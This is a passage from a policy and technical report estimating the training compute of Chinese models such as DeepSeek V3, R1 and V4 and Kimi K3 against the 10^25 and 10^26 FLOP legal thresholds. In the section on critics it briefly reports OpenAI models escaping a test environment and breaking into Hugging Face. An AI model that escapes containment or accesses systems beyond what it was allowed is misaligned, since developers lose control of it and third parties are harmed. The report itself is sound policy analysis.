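# Chinese frontier AI models and the 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP training-compute thresholds

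## The objection and the terms it rests on

The Chinese company DeepSeek released a large language model called V3 in December 2024. On 20 January 2025 it released R1, which it made by training V3 further in step-by-step reasoning. According to Bruegel's *How DeepSeek has changed artificial intelligence and what it means for Europe* (2025), R1 reached the top five on Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard that ranks models by users' votes, and DeepSeek claimed a training cost that was a fraction of its American rivals'. US export controls had limited China's access to the most advanced AI chips. Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) says the controls may have sped up Chinese progress by pushing engineers towards more efficient methods. A week after R1's release, US stocks lost about $1 trillion in value. Thierer (2025), a policy analyst at the R Street Institute,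 put the loss for the chipmaker Nvidia alone at $589 billion.

The two models also raised a question about laws that base a developer's duties partly on how much computation it used to train a model. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. California's SB 53, which the governor signed in September 2025, and New York's RAISE Act set the threshold at 10^26. Critics argue that if a Chinese company can match the best American models with less computation, such laws burden American developers and exempt their Chinese rivals.

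### What the thresholds measure

A language model consists mainly of parameters, which are numbers that the developer's software adjusts during training until the model predicts text well. The text goes in as tokens, short pieces that average about three quarters of a word. Each token requires many additions and multiplications involving the parameters. Each of these is a floating-point operation, or FLOP, and training compute is the total number of FLOP used in training. It grows with the number of parameters and the number of tokens.

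FLOP here measures an amount of computation, not a speed. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of an Nvidia A100 chip, which can perform up to 312 trillion operations per second. At that speed, it completes 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week. A developer would therefore need about 1,000 of these chips running at full speed for a year to reach 10^25 FLOP, and about 10,000 to reach 10^26. In practice it would need more, because chips seldom run at full speed. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) confused the two quantities in its analysis of SB 53, where it gave an earlier bill's threshold in operations "per second". CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* places GPT-4, Gemini 1 Ultra and Claude 3 Opus, three leading American models of 2023 and early 2024, at about 10^25 FLOP.

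V3 is a mixture-of-experts model. Its parameters are divided into groups called "experts", and the model uses only a few groups to process each token. Training compute depends on the number of parameters used for each token, called active parameters, not on the total. A developer can therefore train a very large model with the compute that a much smaller one would need. Bruegel explains that the idea dates from 1991 and that DeepSeek's contribution was to apply it on a far larger scale.

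Developers usually train models in two stages. Pre-training is the long first run on general text. Post-training is the fine-tuning and reinforcement learning that follow, in which the developer shows the model good answers or rewards it for producing them. R1 is V3 with more post-training. Distillation means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, which can transfer abilities with far fewer operations than learning them from raw text. OpenAI alleged that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models.

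V3 and R1 are also open-weight models, which means anyone can download the trained parameters and run them. Microsoft, for instance, soon offered R1 to its cloud customers.

### Why lawmakers chose compute

Compute thresholds entered law before anyone had defended them at length. The first was in President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*. The EU adopted its own in June 2024. California's legislature passed one that year in SB 1047, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill. President Trump revoked Biden's order on taking office.

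Heim and Koessler, writing at the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, gave the first full statement of the case for compute thresholds. Their main reason is scaling laws, the regularities by which models make smaller prediction errors as developers use more compute. Smaller errors tend to go with greater abilities, which people could misuse. A developer can also estimate compute before training begins, from the model's design and planned training data, whereas nobody can test a model's abilities before it exists. A company that rents out chips can check the figure without seeing the developer's secrets. Because compute costs money, a high threshold spares small companies and universities. Heim and Koessler estimate that the final training run costs roughly $7 million at 10^25 FLOP and $70 million at 10^26, on optimistic assumptions about chip rental and excluding staff and earlier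 experiments. Finally, a developer cannot easily evade the measure, because using less compute with the same methods produces a weaker model.

They call compute a "very crude proxy" for risk because it correlates with prediction error, error with ability, and ability with risk, and each of these links is loose. They want to use it only as an "initial filter". In their view, a model above the threshold should undergo testing and risk assessment, and the results should determine which safeguards its developer has to adopt, apart from a few precautions that apply whatever the results.

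Heim and Koessler also anticipated the problem that DeepSeek made famous a few months later. As training methods improve, models need less compute to reach a given level of ability, so models at that level fall below a fixed threshold. Heim and Koessler expected this to happen gradually. Falling chip prices, by contrast, are a reason to raise the threshold, because they bring smaller developers above it.

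### The four premises

Spelled out, the objection has four premises:

1. Chinese developers train their leading models with less compute than the thresholds.
2. These models match the American models above the thresholds.
3. The duties therefore fall on American developers and not on Chinese ones.
4. The duties cost enough to affect competition.

The objection depends on all of them. If Chinese models stay below the thresholds but are clearly weaker than the American models above them, the laws exempt weaker models, as a filter is meant to do. If the models are equally strong but the duties amount to publishing documents that the large companies publish anyway, the laws treat competitors unequally without much effect on who wins.

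Low training compute also does not show by itself that Chinese developers escape the duties. The thresholds apply to developers of any nationality, and the European Commission can place the heavier duties on a model below 10^25 FLOP by designating it individually. The American threshold is also ten times the European one, so the claim that Chinese models fall below the threshold may be true for California but false for Europe.

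Dario Amodei, the head of DeepSeek's American competitor Anthropic, disputed early on that DeepSeek had upset the relation between compute and ability. According to Bruegel, he estimated that DeepSeek had cut training costs about eightfold but that its performance was still behind the most advanced models by a factor of two. That left a net gain of about fourfold, which he considered in line with the industry's usual progress. His argument addresses the surprise at DeepSeek's results better than it addresses the legal problem. If fourfold gains are ordinary, then ordinary progress lets both Chinese and American developers reach a given level of ability with less compute, and a fixed threshold becomes less reliable at capturing models of that ability.

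### Who has argued it

The critics who come closest to the objection each argue a part of it, and they have different laws in mind.

For the EU AI Act, the closest version of the objection is in CSIS's *DeepSeek*, an early 2025 analysis by Laura Caroli, then at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. She put R1 "well below" 10^25 FLOP and considered two ways the EU's AI Office might classify it. If the office treated R1 as mere fine-tuning of an existing model, R1 and similar models would escape almost all of the Act's rules, while OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic carried the heaviest duties. Caroli thought this outcome perhaps the least desirable one for American companies, but the main winners in it were European start-ups that copied DeepSeek's methods. If the office instead counted R1 as a new model, and possibly designated it as a systemic-risk model despite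 its low compute, DeepSeek and the American companies would be on a level footing. She recommended that the office at least count R1 as a new model. Her analysis covers low compute, comparable ability and unequal duties, and she treats the inequality as something regulators could avoid.

In the debate on California's SB 53, the California Chamber of Commerce, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and TechNet argued in a joint letter that small entities can build risky models with abilities similar to those of large developers, and cited DeepSeek as proof. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection reprinted the letter in September 2025. The groups were objecting to the revenue test. SB 53 reserves its main duties for developers that have trained a model above 10^26 FLOP and whose annual revenue, with affiliates, exceeds $500 million, and the groups wanted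 the law to apply based on a model's risk instead of the company's size. They took the point from an expert group that Newsom had convened after his veto, which had cited DeepSeek as a reason not to sort developers by size. Dropping the revenue test would not have brought R1 under the law, because R1 was trained with far less than 10^26 FLOP.

The same letter objects that the bill misses "small but malicious models" and imposes significant costs on "performant but responsible ones". SIIA (2024), a software industry association, used almost the same words in a coalition letter against SB 1047 in May 2024, where they did concern equating a model's size with its risk. In his veto message that September, Newsom likewise warned that smaller models might prove as dangerous as those the bill covered. The argument therefore predates DeepSeek's V3, which gave it a Chinese example. Neither industry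 letter estimates the costs in its passages on this point.

OpenAI made the most direct argument about competition with China. In a letter to Newsom, *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*, the company's head of global affairs wrote that Chinese companies "are unlikely to abide by US state laws" and would benefit from rules that burden their American competitors (Lehane, 2025). This argument depends on jurisdiction, not compute. If it is right, a Chinese developer would gain the same advantage with a model trained far above 10^26 FLOP, and no change to the threshold would help. Lehane proposed that California treat developers as compliant once they had signed the EU's AI code of practice or a safety agreement with a US federal agency.

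A year later, after its own models had escaped a test environment and broken into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, OpenAI asked California for stricter rules. In August 2026 it called for SB 53 to require monitoring of models during training and stronger cybersecurity, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*. OpenAI said that safeguards of this kind had caused it "great cost and delays to frontier research". But this is weak evidence about the burden of SB 53 as it stands, because OpenAI was describing measures it wants California to add. Darren Kimura, who runs a company that specialises in AI control systems, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the additions would weigh most on smaller developers and could protect OpenAI from them. On his account, the burden depends on a company's size rather than on whether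 it is American or Chinese.

Supporters of SB 53 say its duties add little burden. Encode (2025), an advocacy group that sponsored the bill, wrote that the requirements were minimal compared with what large developers already did voluntarily. Anthropic, which would have to comply, endorsed the bill on similar grounds.

Thierer's testimony at an April 2025 House subcommittee hearing on DeepSeek matches the objection less closely than its subject suggests, because it contains no argument about compute thresholds. He told the subcommittee that China had caught up, and asked Congress to override or suspend what he called a confusing patchwork of almost 1,000 state and local AI proposals. He also quoted David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, who said that Biden's executive order "hamstrung American AI companies without asking whether China would do the same". That order included a threshold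 of 10^26 FLOP, but Sacks was complaining about the order as a whole. Both men object to regulation in general, and would object just as much if lawmakers chose a better trigger.

Other critics object to the thresholds without mentioning China. In *Beyond FLOPs* (2026), the lawyers Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn argue that any FLOP threshold will catch some harmless models and miss some dangerous ones. They add that developers might stop training just short of the threshold and release worse models as a result. Matthew Mittelsteadt of the Cato Institute told Reason, a libertarian magazine, that a lot of training does not in itself make a model intelligent or risky, though he was discussing a US export rule. These arguments bear on whether compute tracks ability, but they do not show that the thresholds favour any country.

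### The complaint about small systems

Rights advocates also cite DeepSeek against compute thresholds, but for a different purpose. In *Bigger Might Not Be Better*, van der Geest (2025), of the human rights organisation ARTICLE 19, argues that harm depends on where and how an institution uses a system. Her main case is the Dutch tax agency, which looked for benefits fraud with a simple risk-profiling algorithm that drew on traits such as dual nationality and income. The agency wrongly pursued families for debts, with consequences that included family separations and suicides. The algorithm needed only modest computing power, and no threshold for general-purpose models, whether at 10^25 FLOP or a thousandth of that, would have covered it.

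This complaint would apply even if China had no AI industry. It concerns the people a system affects rather than the companies competing to sell one, and it leads to a demand for more regulation, through rules on particular uses and assessments of their effects. BSA, another software industry association, also wanted SB 53 to address high-risk uses instead of models with broad abilities. Heim and Koessler agree with much of this. They think most AI rules should not depend on training compute, and that bias in hiring, education or public services calls for rules on those uses, which the EU AI Act contains in separate chapters.

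## How much compute DeepSeek-V3 used, and how such figures are worked out

The objection's first premise is quantitative, and outsiders can check it fairly well for V3. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives the model's size, the number of tokens it trained on and the chip time it used. Size and tokens give an estimate of about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, a third of the European threshold and a thirtieth of the Californian one. The chip time provides a check on that estimate.

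### Counting operations from the model

A model processes a token in a forward pass, which ends in a prediction. The chips multiply numbers that represent the token by the model's parameters and add up the products. This takes about two operations per active parameter, a multiplication and an addition. In training, a backward pass follows, in which the software calculates how to change each parameter to reduce the error.

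Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models*, a guide from a research institute that keeps a database of AI models, explains why the backward pass costs about twice as much. At each layer of the model, the software calculates how the error depends on the layer's parameters. It also calculates how the error depends on the layer's inputs, because it needs that result for the layer before. Each calculation takes about as many operations as the forward pass. The backward pass therefore costs four operations per parameter, and the two passes together cost six:

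training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × tokens

Updating the parameters adds little compute, because it happens only once per batch of text. For most of V3's training, a batch held about 60 million tokens.

V3 has 37 billion active parameters, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens:

6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

The result depends on whether the formula uses active or total parameters. The correct count includes only the active experts, as in Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the guide to its database. Using all 671 billion of V3's parameters would give 6 × 10^25 FLOP, well above the European threshold.

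The formula is a rule of thumb, and its estimate for V3 is somewhat low because it leaves out part of the work of attention, the mechanism by which a model relates each token to the tokens before it. The omitted work grows with the length of the text. Epoch also gives a more detailed count for attention layers. Applied to V3's published dimensions (61 layers, 128 attention heads per layer and stretches of text of about 4,000 tokens), this count adds 10 to 20 billion operations per token to a forward pass that otherwise takes 74 billion, raising V3's training compute to between 3.7 and 4.2 × 10^24 FLOP. The lower figures apply if the software skips comparisons with later tokens, which the model isn't allowed to use. DeepSeek also trained V3 to predict one token further ahead, using an extra layer, which adds a few per cent more.

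### Checking the count against the chips

DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips. The H800 is a version of Nvidia's H100 for the Chinese market, with the same peak speed but slower memory and slower connections between chips. The technical report gives the chip time in GPU-hours (one chip working for one hour). Pre-training took 2.664 million GPU-hours. DeepSeek used another 119,000 to teach the model to handle longer texts and 5,000 for post-training, for a total of 2.788 million.

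An H800 can perform at most about 9.89 × 10^14 operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic, the usual format for training, which stores each number in 16 binary digits. At that speed throughout, V3's chips would have performed:

(2.788 × 10^6 hours) × (3,600 seconds) × (9.89 × 10^14) ≈ 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP

Chips fall short of their peak speed because they spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from one another. The share of the peak that they achieve is called utilisation. Epoch puts it at 30 to 50 per cent for typical large runs. For H800s, Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, assume only 15 to 35 per cent, because of the slower memory and connections. V3's GPU-hours give these totals at different speeds:

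| Average speed of the chips | Operations in 2.788 million GPU-hours |
|---|---|
| 15% of 16-bit peak | 1.5 × 10^24 |
| 33% of 16-bit peak | 3.3 × 10^24 |
| 50% of 16-bit peak | 5.0 × 10^24 |
| 100% of 16-bit peak | 9.9 × 10^24 |
| 100% of 8-bit peak | 2.0 × 10^25 |

The compute estimates based on the model and on the chips agree if the chips ran at about a third of their 16-bit peak. This is only weak confirmation, because that fraction is worked out by setting the two estimates equal. But the fraction is plausible, so DeepSeek's numbers are consistent with each other. If it had come out at 90 per cent or 3 per cent, at least one of those numbers would have been suspect.

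The table includes the last row because V3's chips did most of their heavy multiplication in 8-bit arithmetic. These numbers are less exact than 16-bit ones, but the chips can process them up to twice as fast. An 8-bit operation still counts as one operation, and Epoch doesn't adjust for precision. At full 8-bit speed, V3's GPU-hours would allow about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, twice the European threshold. Denain and Wu use a lower 8-bit peak for the H800, which would reduce the figure to 1.5 × 10^25.

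V3's training cannot have come close to that ceiling. DeepSeek kept several parts of the model in 16-bit or 32-bit arithmetic, including the attention calculations and the final layer that produces the prediction, because lower precision would have made training unstable. It also used 20 of each chip's 132 processing units to move data between chips, which left the fast multiplication circuits in those units idle. To pass 10^25 FLOP, the chips would have had to average more than half of their 8-bit peak despite these limits. With 37 billion active parameters, using 2 × 10^25 FLOP would also have required about 90 trillion tokens of text, six times the number DeepSeek reported.

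### What R1's training added

R1's training compute is V3's plus the compute used for R1's extra post-training. The first version of the R1 paper, in January 2025, gave no cost for that post-training. DeepSeek released its first estimate that September with the peer-reviewed version in Nature, according to CTV News' *China's DeepSeek says its hit AI model cost just US$294,000 to train*. The costs are in the supplement to the Nature version, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, and in an appendix to the updated preprint, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025).

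DeepSeek first trained R1-Zero, a trial model that learned to reason by reinforcement learning alone, which took 101,000 GPU-hours. Producing examples for fine-tuning took another 5,000, and training R1 itself took 41,000. The total of 147,000 GPU-hours is about 5 per cent of what V3 used. TechSpot's *In rare disclosure, DeepSeek claims R1 model training cost just $294K* describes the training as 80 hours on 512 chips, which covers only R1 itself. R1-Zero had already used 512 chips for 198 hours.

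R1's extra training took 147,000 GPU-hours, which would come to 5.2 × 10^23 FLOP if the chips ran at full 16-bit speed throughout. Adding even this unreachable maximum to V3's 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP would give a total of only 3.8 × 10^24. Reinforcement learning runs well below peak speed because the model spends much of the time generating answers, which uses the chips less efficiently than training on existing text. Denain and Wu assume 5 to 20 per cent utilisation for reinforcement learning in their main text and 1 to 10 per cent in their appendix. On those assumptions, R1's extra training used between 5 × 10^21 and 10^23 FLOP, at most about 3 per cent of V3's compute.

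Guo and colleagues published enough detail to estimate R1-Zero's training compute separately. Training ran for 10,400 steps, and at each step the model generated 16 answers to each of 32 questions. Answers were limited to 32,768 tokens until step 8,200 and to 65,536 after that. If every answer had reached the limit, the model would have generated about 210 billion tokens. Generating a token takes two operations per active parameter and training on it takes six, so the total would be about 6 × 10^22 FLOP, not counting the extra attention computation for long texts. Most answers were much shorter than the limit. Fine-tuning used even less compute. It had about 800,000 examples averaging some 5,400 tokens each, and even three passes over them would take less than a thousandth of V3's compute.

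R1's training compute is therefore of the same order of magnitude as V3's, but its abilities improved far more than its compute increased. In DeepSeek's own tests, V3 solved 39 per cent of the problems in a 2024 American mathematics competition for school students, and R1 solved 80 per cent.

### Estimating compute from benchmark scores

Both ways of counting need facts that many developers keep secret. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic do not usually say how large their models are or how many tokens they trained on. For such models, Epoch often estimates compute from their scores on benchmarks instead, which are standard sets of test questions.

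Epoch starts with models whose training compute and benchmark scores are both known. For each benchmark, it fits an S-shaped curve relating score to compute. It then uses the curve to estimate the compute of a model for which only the score is known. It repeats this for every available benchmark and takes the median estimate.

To test the method, Epoch AI applied it to models whose compute it already knew, leaving each one out of the curves in turn. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. For DeepSeek-V2, V3's predecessor, the method gave 4.6 × 10^24 FLOP, but the true figure was 1.0 × 10^24. For Qwen2.5-72B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, it gave 1.5 × 10^25 instead of 7.9 × 10^24, which would have moved the model from below the European threshold to above it. The method underestimated the compute of Meta's largest Llama 3 model by a third, giving 2.6 × 10^25.

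The error for DeepSeek-V2 arose because a benchmark curve shows how much compute a model of ordinary efficiency would need for a given score, so it overestimates the compute of a model that reached that score with less. Epoch tries to limit this problem by fitting the curves only to models at least as efficient as the Llama 3 family. It does not use the method for reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1, which gain part of their performance from longer computation when they answer. It also declined to use it for Gemini 2.0 Pro, because that model was newer than the others and general progress in training methods would have inflated the result.

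Benchmark estimates can't be used to test whether Chinese models do more with less compute, because they assume a fixed relation between compute and ability, and the objection is that this relation isn't fixed. Epoch advises leaving them out of any study of that relation.

This affects the American side of the comparison more than the Chinese side. Epoch used benchmark scores to estimate that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one of the models DeepSeek compared V3 with, took 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP to train. That is eleven times V3's compute, but an error of average size could put the ratio as low as 5 or as high as 24. Anthropic's Dario Amodei said the model cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, which gives Epoch's estimate some outside support.

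### How precise the estimates are

Epoch's database marks each entry with one of three labels. Each label stands for a range within which Epoch is 90 per cent confident that the true value lies:

- Confident: within a factor of 3 of the estimate, up or down. This applies where the developer reported the details or where an estimate needs only minor assumptions, such as a normal utilisation.
- Likely: within a factor of 10. Here some important detail is unclear, for instance the precision of the arithmetic.
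- Speculative: within a factor of about 31. These estimates rest mostly on plausible ranges for facts that the developer did not report.

By these rules V3 would count as Confident, because DeepSeek reported both the parameters and the tokens. The top of the range is three times 3.3 × 10^24, or 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP, just under the European threshold of 10^25.

Epoch uses slightly different labels (high-precision, low-precision and speculative) in a mid-2025 list of models trained with at least 10^25 FLOP. The list has 33 models, none of them from DeepSeek. Epoch names another 22 that it believes are below 10^25 FLOP but cannot confidently rule out. California's 10^26 threshold is even harder for outsiders to apply. Epoch's speculative estimate for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 is 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP, with a probable range of 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26, so the model could be above or below the threshold.

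### What the figure for a final run excludes

All these estimates concern the final training run, which produced the released model. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* states that its costs exclude earlier research and experiments on the model's design, methods and data. For example, DeepSeek tested 8-bit arithmetic on two smaller models before adopting it, training each on about a trillion tokens and comparing it with a 16-bit version. Before training R1, DeepSeek experimented with a 30-billion-parameter model on older A100 chips, and the 147,000 GPU-hours for R1 do not include that work.

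Failed runs are another omission, though probably not a large one, since DeepSeek reports that it never had to roll back V3's pre-training. The compute used to generate training data is harder to account for. DeepSeek used an early R1-series reasoning model to generate data for V3's post-training, and V3's cost table has no entry for training that model. If DeepSeek also trained on the outputs of OpenAI's models, as OpenAI alleged, then DeepSeek's figures also leave out the compute used to generate those outputs, which ran on someone else's chips.

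Denain and Wu, writing for Epoch in March 2026, estimated how much of a developer's research budget goes to final training runs. Two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, had just listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange and had to disclose what they spent on computing for research and development. Denain and Wu converted the training compute of each company's released models to dollars, using assumptions about utilisation and rental prices, and divided it by the disclosed spending. They compared the results with an earlier Epoch estimate for OpenAI in 2024.

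| Company | Spending on R&D compute | Share spent on final runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| Z.ai | $216 million | 12.3% |
| MiniMax | $141 million | 22.6% |

The figure for MiniMax is the least certain. About 40 per cent of its training compute comes from one video model, Hailuo 02, which Denain and Wu estimate cost between $5 million and $51 million. Excluding the Hailuo models lowers the company's share to about 12 per cent, but this is too low because the total still includes research spending on those models.

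Denain and Wu also used the figures to examine the idea that a company behind the leaders should spend a larger share on final runs, because it can learn from them which methods work and so needs fewer experiments. MiniMax fits this pattern, but Z.ai does not. They draw no conclusion because the figures cover only three companies and have wide margins of error.

DeepSeek is not listed on a stock exchange, so a calculation for it can only be an illustration. At the shares in the table, a final run costing $5.6 million would imply total spending of $25 million to $58 million on computing for research and development. That would be equivalent to 1.5 to 3.4 × 10^25 operations, above the European threshold. But this overstates the operations, because Denain and Wu's shares measure money, and a dollar spent on experiments buys fewer operations than a dollar spent on final runs. Experiments use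 chips less efficiently, with more waiting, debugging and failed jobs. Still, V3 is clearly below 10^25 only if the final run alone is counted, so it matters which operations a law includes, as discussed below under what the laws count.

### Doubts about DeepSeek's figures

Most public doubt about DeepSeek's figures has been about cost. V3's reported cost of $5.6 million is the number of GPU-hours multiplied by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour, so it does not show what DeepSeek paid for its chips, staff and research. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* notes that the $294,000 spent training R1 is additional. Other estimates for V3 range from tens of millions to several hundred million dollars, according to The Decoder's *Deepseek says training its R1 model cost just $294,000*. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said in 2023 that training his company's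 foundation models had cost "much more" than $100 million, which made DeepSeek's numbers look implausible to many.

The whole project could have cost much more without changing the training compute, since its cost may include hardware, salaries and years of experiments. The cost of V3's final run is also not suspiciously low for its size. At the same cost per operation, a run of 10^25 FLOP would cost about $17 million, more than twice Heim and Koessler's estimate.

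US officials also suspected DeepSeek of holding H100 chips without authorisation. The Decoder reports that Nvidia confirmed it had delivered the H800s before US export restrictions took effect. The dispute makes little difference to the operation count, because the formula has no term for the type of chip. H100s would have performed the same number of operations on the same model and text, probably in less time.

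Comparing V3 with the thresholds depends on whether DeepSeek reported the size of the training run correctly. V3's weights are public, so anyone can check that it uses 37 billion parameters for each token. But the weights don't show how many tokens the model was trained on, so outsiders must rely on DeepSeek's report for both the 14.8 trillion tokens and the GPU-hours. Those two figures are consistent with each other, but a careful company could also make false figures consistent.

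Benchmark scores also cannot show whether DeepSeek reported all of V3's training compute. A high score with little reported compute could mean that DeepSeek trained V3 efficiently or that it hid part of the training.

Outsiders can calculate how large a misstatement would have to be for V3 to have reached either threshold. To reach 10^25 FLOP with 37 billion active parameters, V3 would have needed about 45 trillion tokens, three times the reported number. At the reported rate of 180,000 GPU-hours per trillion tokens, training would have taken DeepSeek's 2,048 chips five and a half months. V3's training data end in July 2024 and DeepSeek released the model that December, so the company would probably have needed a larger cluster than the one it described, which is possible for a company with undisclosed chips. Reaching 10^26 FLOP would have taken 450 trillion tokens and four and a half years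 on the same cluster, or about eleven times as many chips for five months.

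## Which Chinese models fall below each threshold

Every Chinese model in the table below was trained with less than 10^26 FLOP. Some Chinese models had probably reached 10^25 FLOP even before DeepSeek-V3, and the largest Chinese models of 2026 are either at that threshold or probably above it.

### The models and their compute

For some Chinese models, outsiders can calculate training compute from the developer's own numbers. *Kimi K2* (2025), a technical report from the Beijing start-up Moonshot AI, gives 32 billion active parameters and 15.5 trillion tokens. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) gives both numbers for two models, V4-Pro and the smaller V4-Flash. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, the description that accompanies the download of the company's newest model, lists 104 billion active parameters but no token count. The token count for Kimi K2.5, an upgrade of K2, comes from AgentWiki, an online encyclopedia,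 which is a weaker source than a developer's report. Epoch AI has published its own estimates for several older models.

In the table, "arithmetic" marks a figure worked out here as 6 × active parameters × tokens. No source states those figures.

| Model (developer) | Released | Active parameters | Tokens | Training compute (FLOP) | Source | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4 (Z.ai) | January 2024 | not listed | not listed | 1.2 × 10^25 | Epoch AI | high |
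| GLM-4-Plus (Z.ai) | August 2024 | not listed | not listed | 3.6 × 10^25 | Epoch AI | low |
| Qwen2.5-72B (Alibaba) | September 2024 | not listed | not listed | 7.9 × 10^24 | Epoch AI | high |
| Doubao-pro (ByteDance) | 2024 | not listed | not listed | 2.5 × 10^25 | Epoch AI | high |
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10^24 | arithmetic, from DeepSeek's report | high |
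| Pangu Ultra (Huawei) | April 2025 | not listed | not listed | 1.1 × 10^25 | Epoch AI | high |
| Kimi K2 (Moonshot) | July 2025 | 32 billion | 15.5 trillion | 3.0 × 10^24 | arithmetic, from *Kimi K2* | high |
| Kimi K2.5 (Moonshot) | January 2026 | 32 billion | 15 trillion, perhaps on top of K2's | 2.9 to 5.9 × 10^24 | arithmetic, from AgentWiki | low |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | April 2026 | 13 billion | 32 trillion | 2.5 × 10^24 | arithmetic, from *DeepSeek-V4* | high |
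| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | April 2026 | 49 billion | 33 trillion | 9.7 × 10^24 | arithmetic, from *DeepSeek-V4* | high |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot) | July 2026 | 104 billion | not published | 1.0 to 3.1 × 10^25 | arithmetic, assuming 16 to 50 trillion tokens | low |

K2.5's training compute is given as a range because the model may have started from the finished K2. In that case, its full training includes K2's 15.5 trillion tokens as well as its own 15 trillion. The total is below 10^25 FLOP either way.

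### Chinese models above 10^25 before DeepSeek-V3

GLM-4-Plus, which Z.ai (also known as Zhipu AI) released four months before V3, has the highest estimate in the table. That estimate is also one of the least certain, because Epoch based it on benchmark scores. An error as large as the one this method produced for DeepSeek-V2 would put GLM-4-Plus at about 8 × 10^24 FLOP, below the European threshold.

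GLM-4 and Doubao-pro are better evidence that Chinese companies had passed 10^25 by then, because Epoch calculated both from parameters and tokens. Both could still be below the threshold, since Epoch says such estimates can be off by a factor of three. GLM-4 is only a fifth above the threshold, and Doubao-pro, at two and a half times the threshold, would fall just below it if its estimate were three times too high. But all of these models could be below 10^25 only if Epoch had overestimated every one.

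Epoch describes Yi Lightning, from the start-up 01.AI, as trained with just under 10^25 FLOP. It could not confidently rule out that two Chinese video generators, Kling and Seedance, exceeded that threshold. Epoch says it found Chinese models partly by searching leaderboards that specialise in them, so a model that its developer never entered or described could be missing from the list.

DeepSeek was unusual among Chinese developers in 2024 in that V3 used less training compute than was typical of the country's largest models. Critics who generalised from V3 to Chinese AI as a whole chose the example that best suited their argument.

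### DeepSeek-V4-Pro, at the European threshold

V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters in total, of which it uses 49 billion for each token. DeepSeek trained it on 33 trillion tokens:

6 × (49 × 10^9) × (33 × 10^12) ≈ 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP

This estimate is 3 per cent below 10^25. DeepSeek rounded both published numbers, but even the upper limits of that rounding, 49.5 billion parameters and 33.5 trillion tokens, would give 9.95 × 10^24, which is still below the threshold.

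The omitted part of attention probably closes the gap. *DeepSeek-V4* describes an attention mechanism that reduces computation by merging earlier tokens into combined entries. About half of the 61 layers merge every four tokens into one entry, and the others merge every 128. Every layer also attends individually to up to 128 of the most recent tokens. DeepSeek began training on texts of about 4,000 tokens. At that length, a token attends to at most 1,152 entries in a layer that merges by fours and at most 160 in a layer that merges by 128s.

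Attention takes about 262,000 operations per entry in each layer (128 heads × 512 numbers per head × 4 operations per number). Across all layers, that comes to 6 to 10 billion operations per token in a forward pass, with the lower figure applying if the software skips later tokens. The simple formula gives 98 billion operations for the same pass, so attention adds 6 to 11 per cent. Including it brings V4-Pro's training compute to between 1.03 and 1.07 × 10^25 FLOP, just above the 10^25 threshold.

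The estimate also omits several other things that would raise it. DeepSeek lengthened the training texts in stages to a million tokens, which increases the compute needed for attention. As with V3, it also trained the model to predict one token further ahead, which adds a few per cent. V4's training was also less smooth than V3's. DeepSeek describes repeated spikes in the model's error and says that going back to an earlier state helped only temporarily. Each return repeats work that the 33 trillion tokens may not include.

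Post-training adds to this compute. DeepSeek first trained a separate specialist model for each field, such as mathematics, coding and following instructions, using fine-tuning and then reinforcement learning. It then trained a single model to imitate the specialists. If these steps used a little over 3 per cent as much compute as pre-training, the total would reach 10^25 FLOP even without the compute used for attention.

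V4-Pro's training compute is therefore slightly below the European threshold by the simple formula and probably slightly above it by a fuller count. DeepSeek can determine from its own records whether the model crosses the threshold, though the answer may depend on which operations must be counted under the law. By either count, V4-Pro's training compute is about a tenth of the American threshold.

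DeepSeek trained V4-Flash with a quarter of 10^25 FLOP and released it alongside a larger model that is at the 10^25 threshold. V4-Flash has only 13 billion active parameters, so it took less compute to train than V3, even though DeepSeek used more than twice as many tokens. In DeepSeek's internal tests, V4-Flash's base model beat V3.2's base model on most benchmarks. V3.2 is a later member of the V3 family.

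### Kimi K3, probably between the thresholds

Moonshot launched K3 on 16 July 2026 and released its trained parameters and a technical report on 27 July. The report gives 104.2 billion active parameters out of a total of 2.78 trillion. A programmer's independent reconstruction of the architecture, published on GitHub as *Kimi K3*, arrives at 104.1 billion active parameters, so this part of the calculation is reliable. *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works* noted that Moonshot had not disclosed the active count at launch, and an early outside estimate of 50 billion was about half the actual number.

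The number of tokens is missing. 腾讯科技's *一文读懂Kimi K3 预训练*, an analysis by the technology desk of the Chinese company Tencent, says that Moonshot disclosed neither the tokens nor the GPU-hours nor the number and type of chips. An estimate therefore has to run the other way, from the threshold to the tokens that K3 would need:

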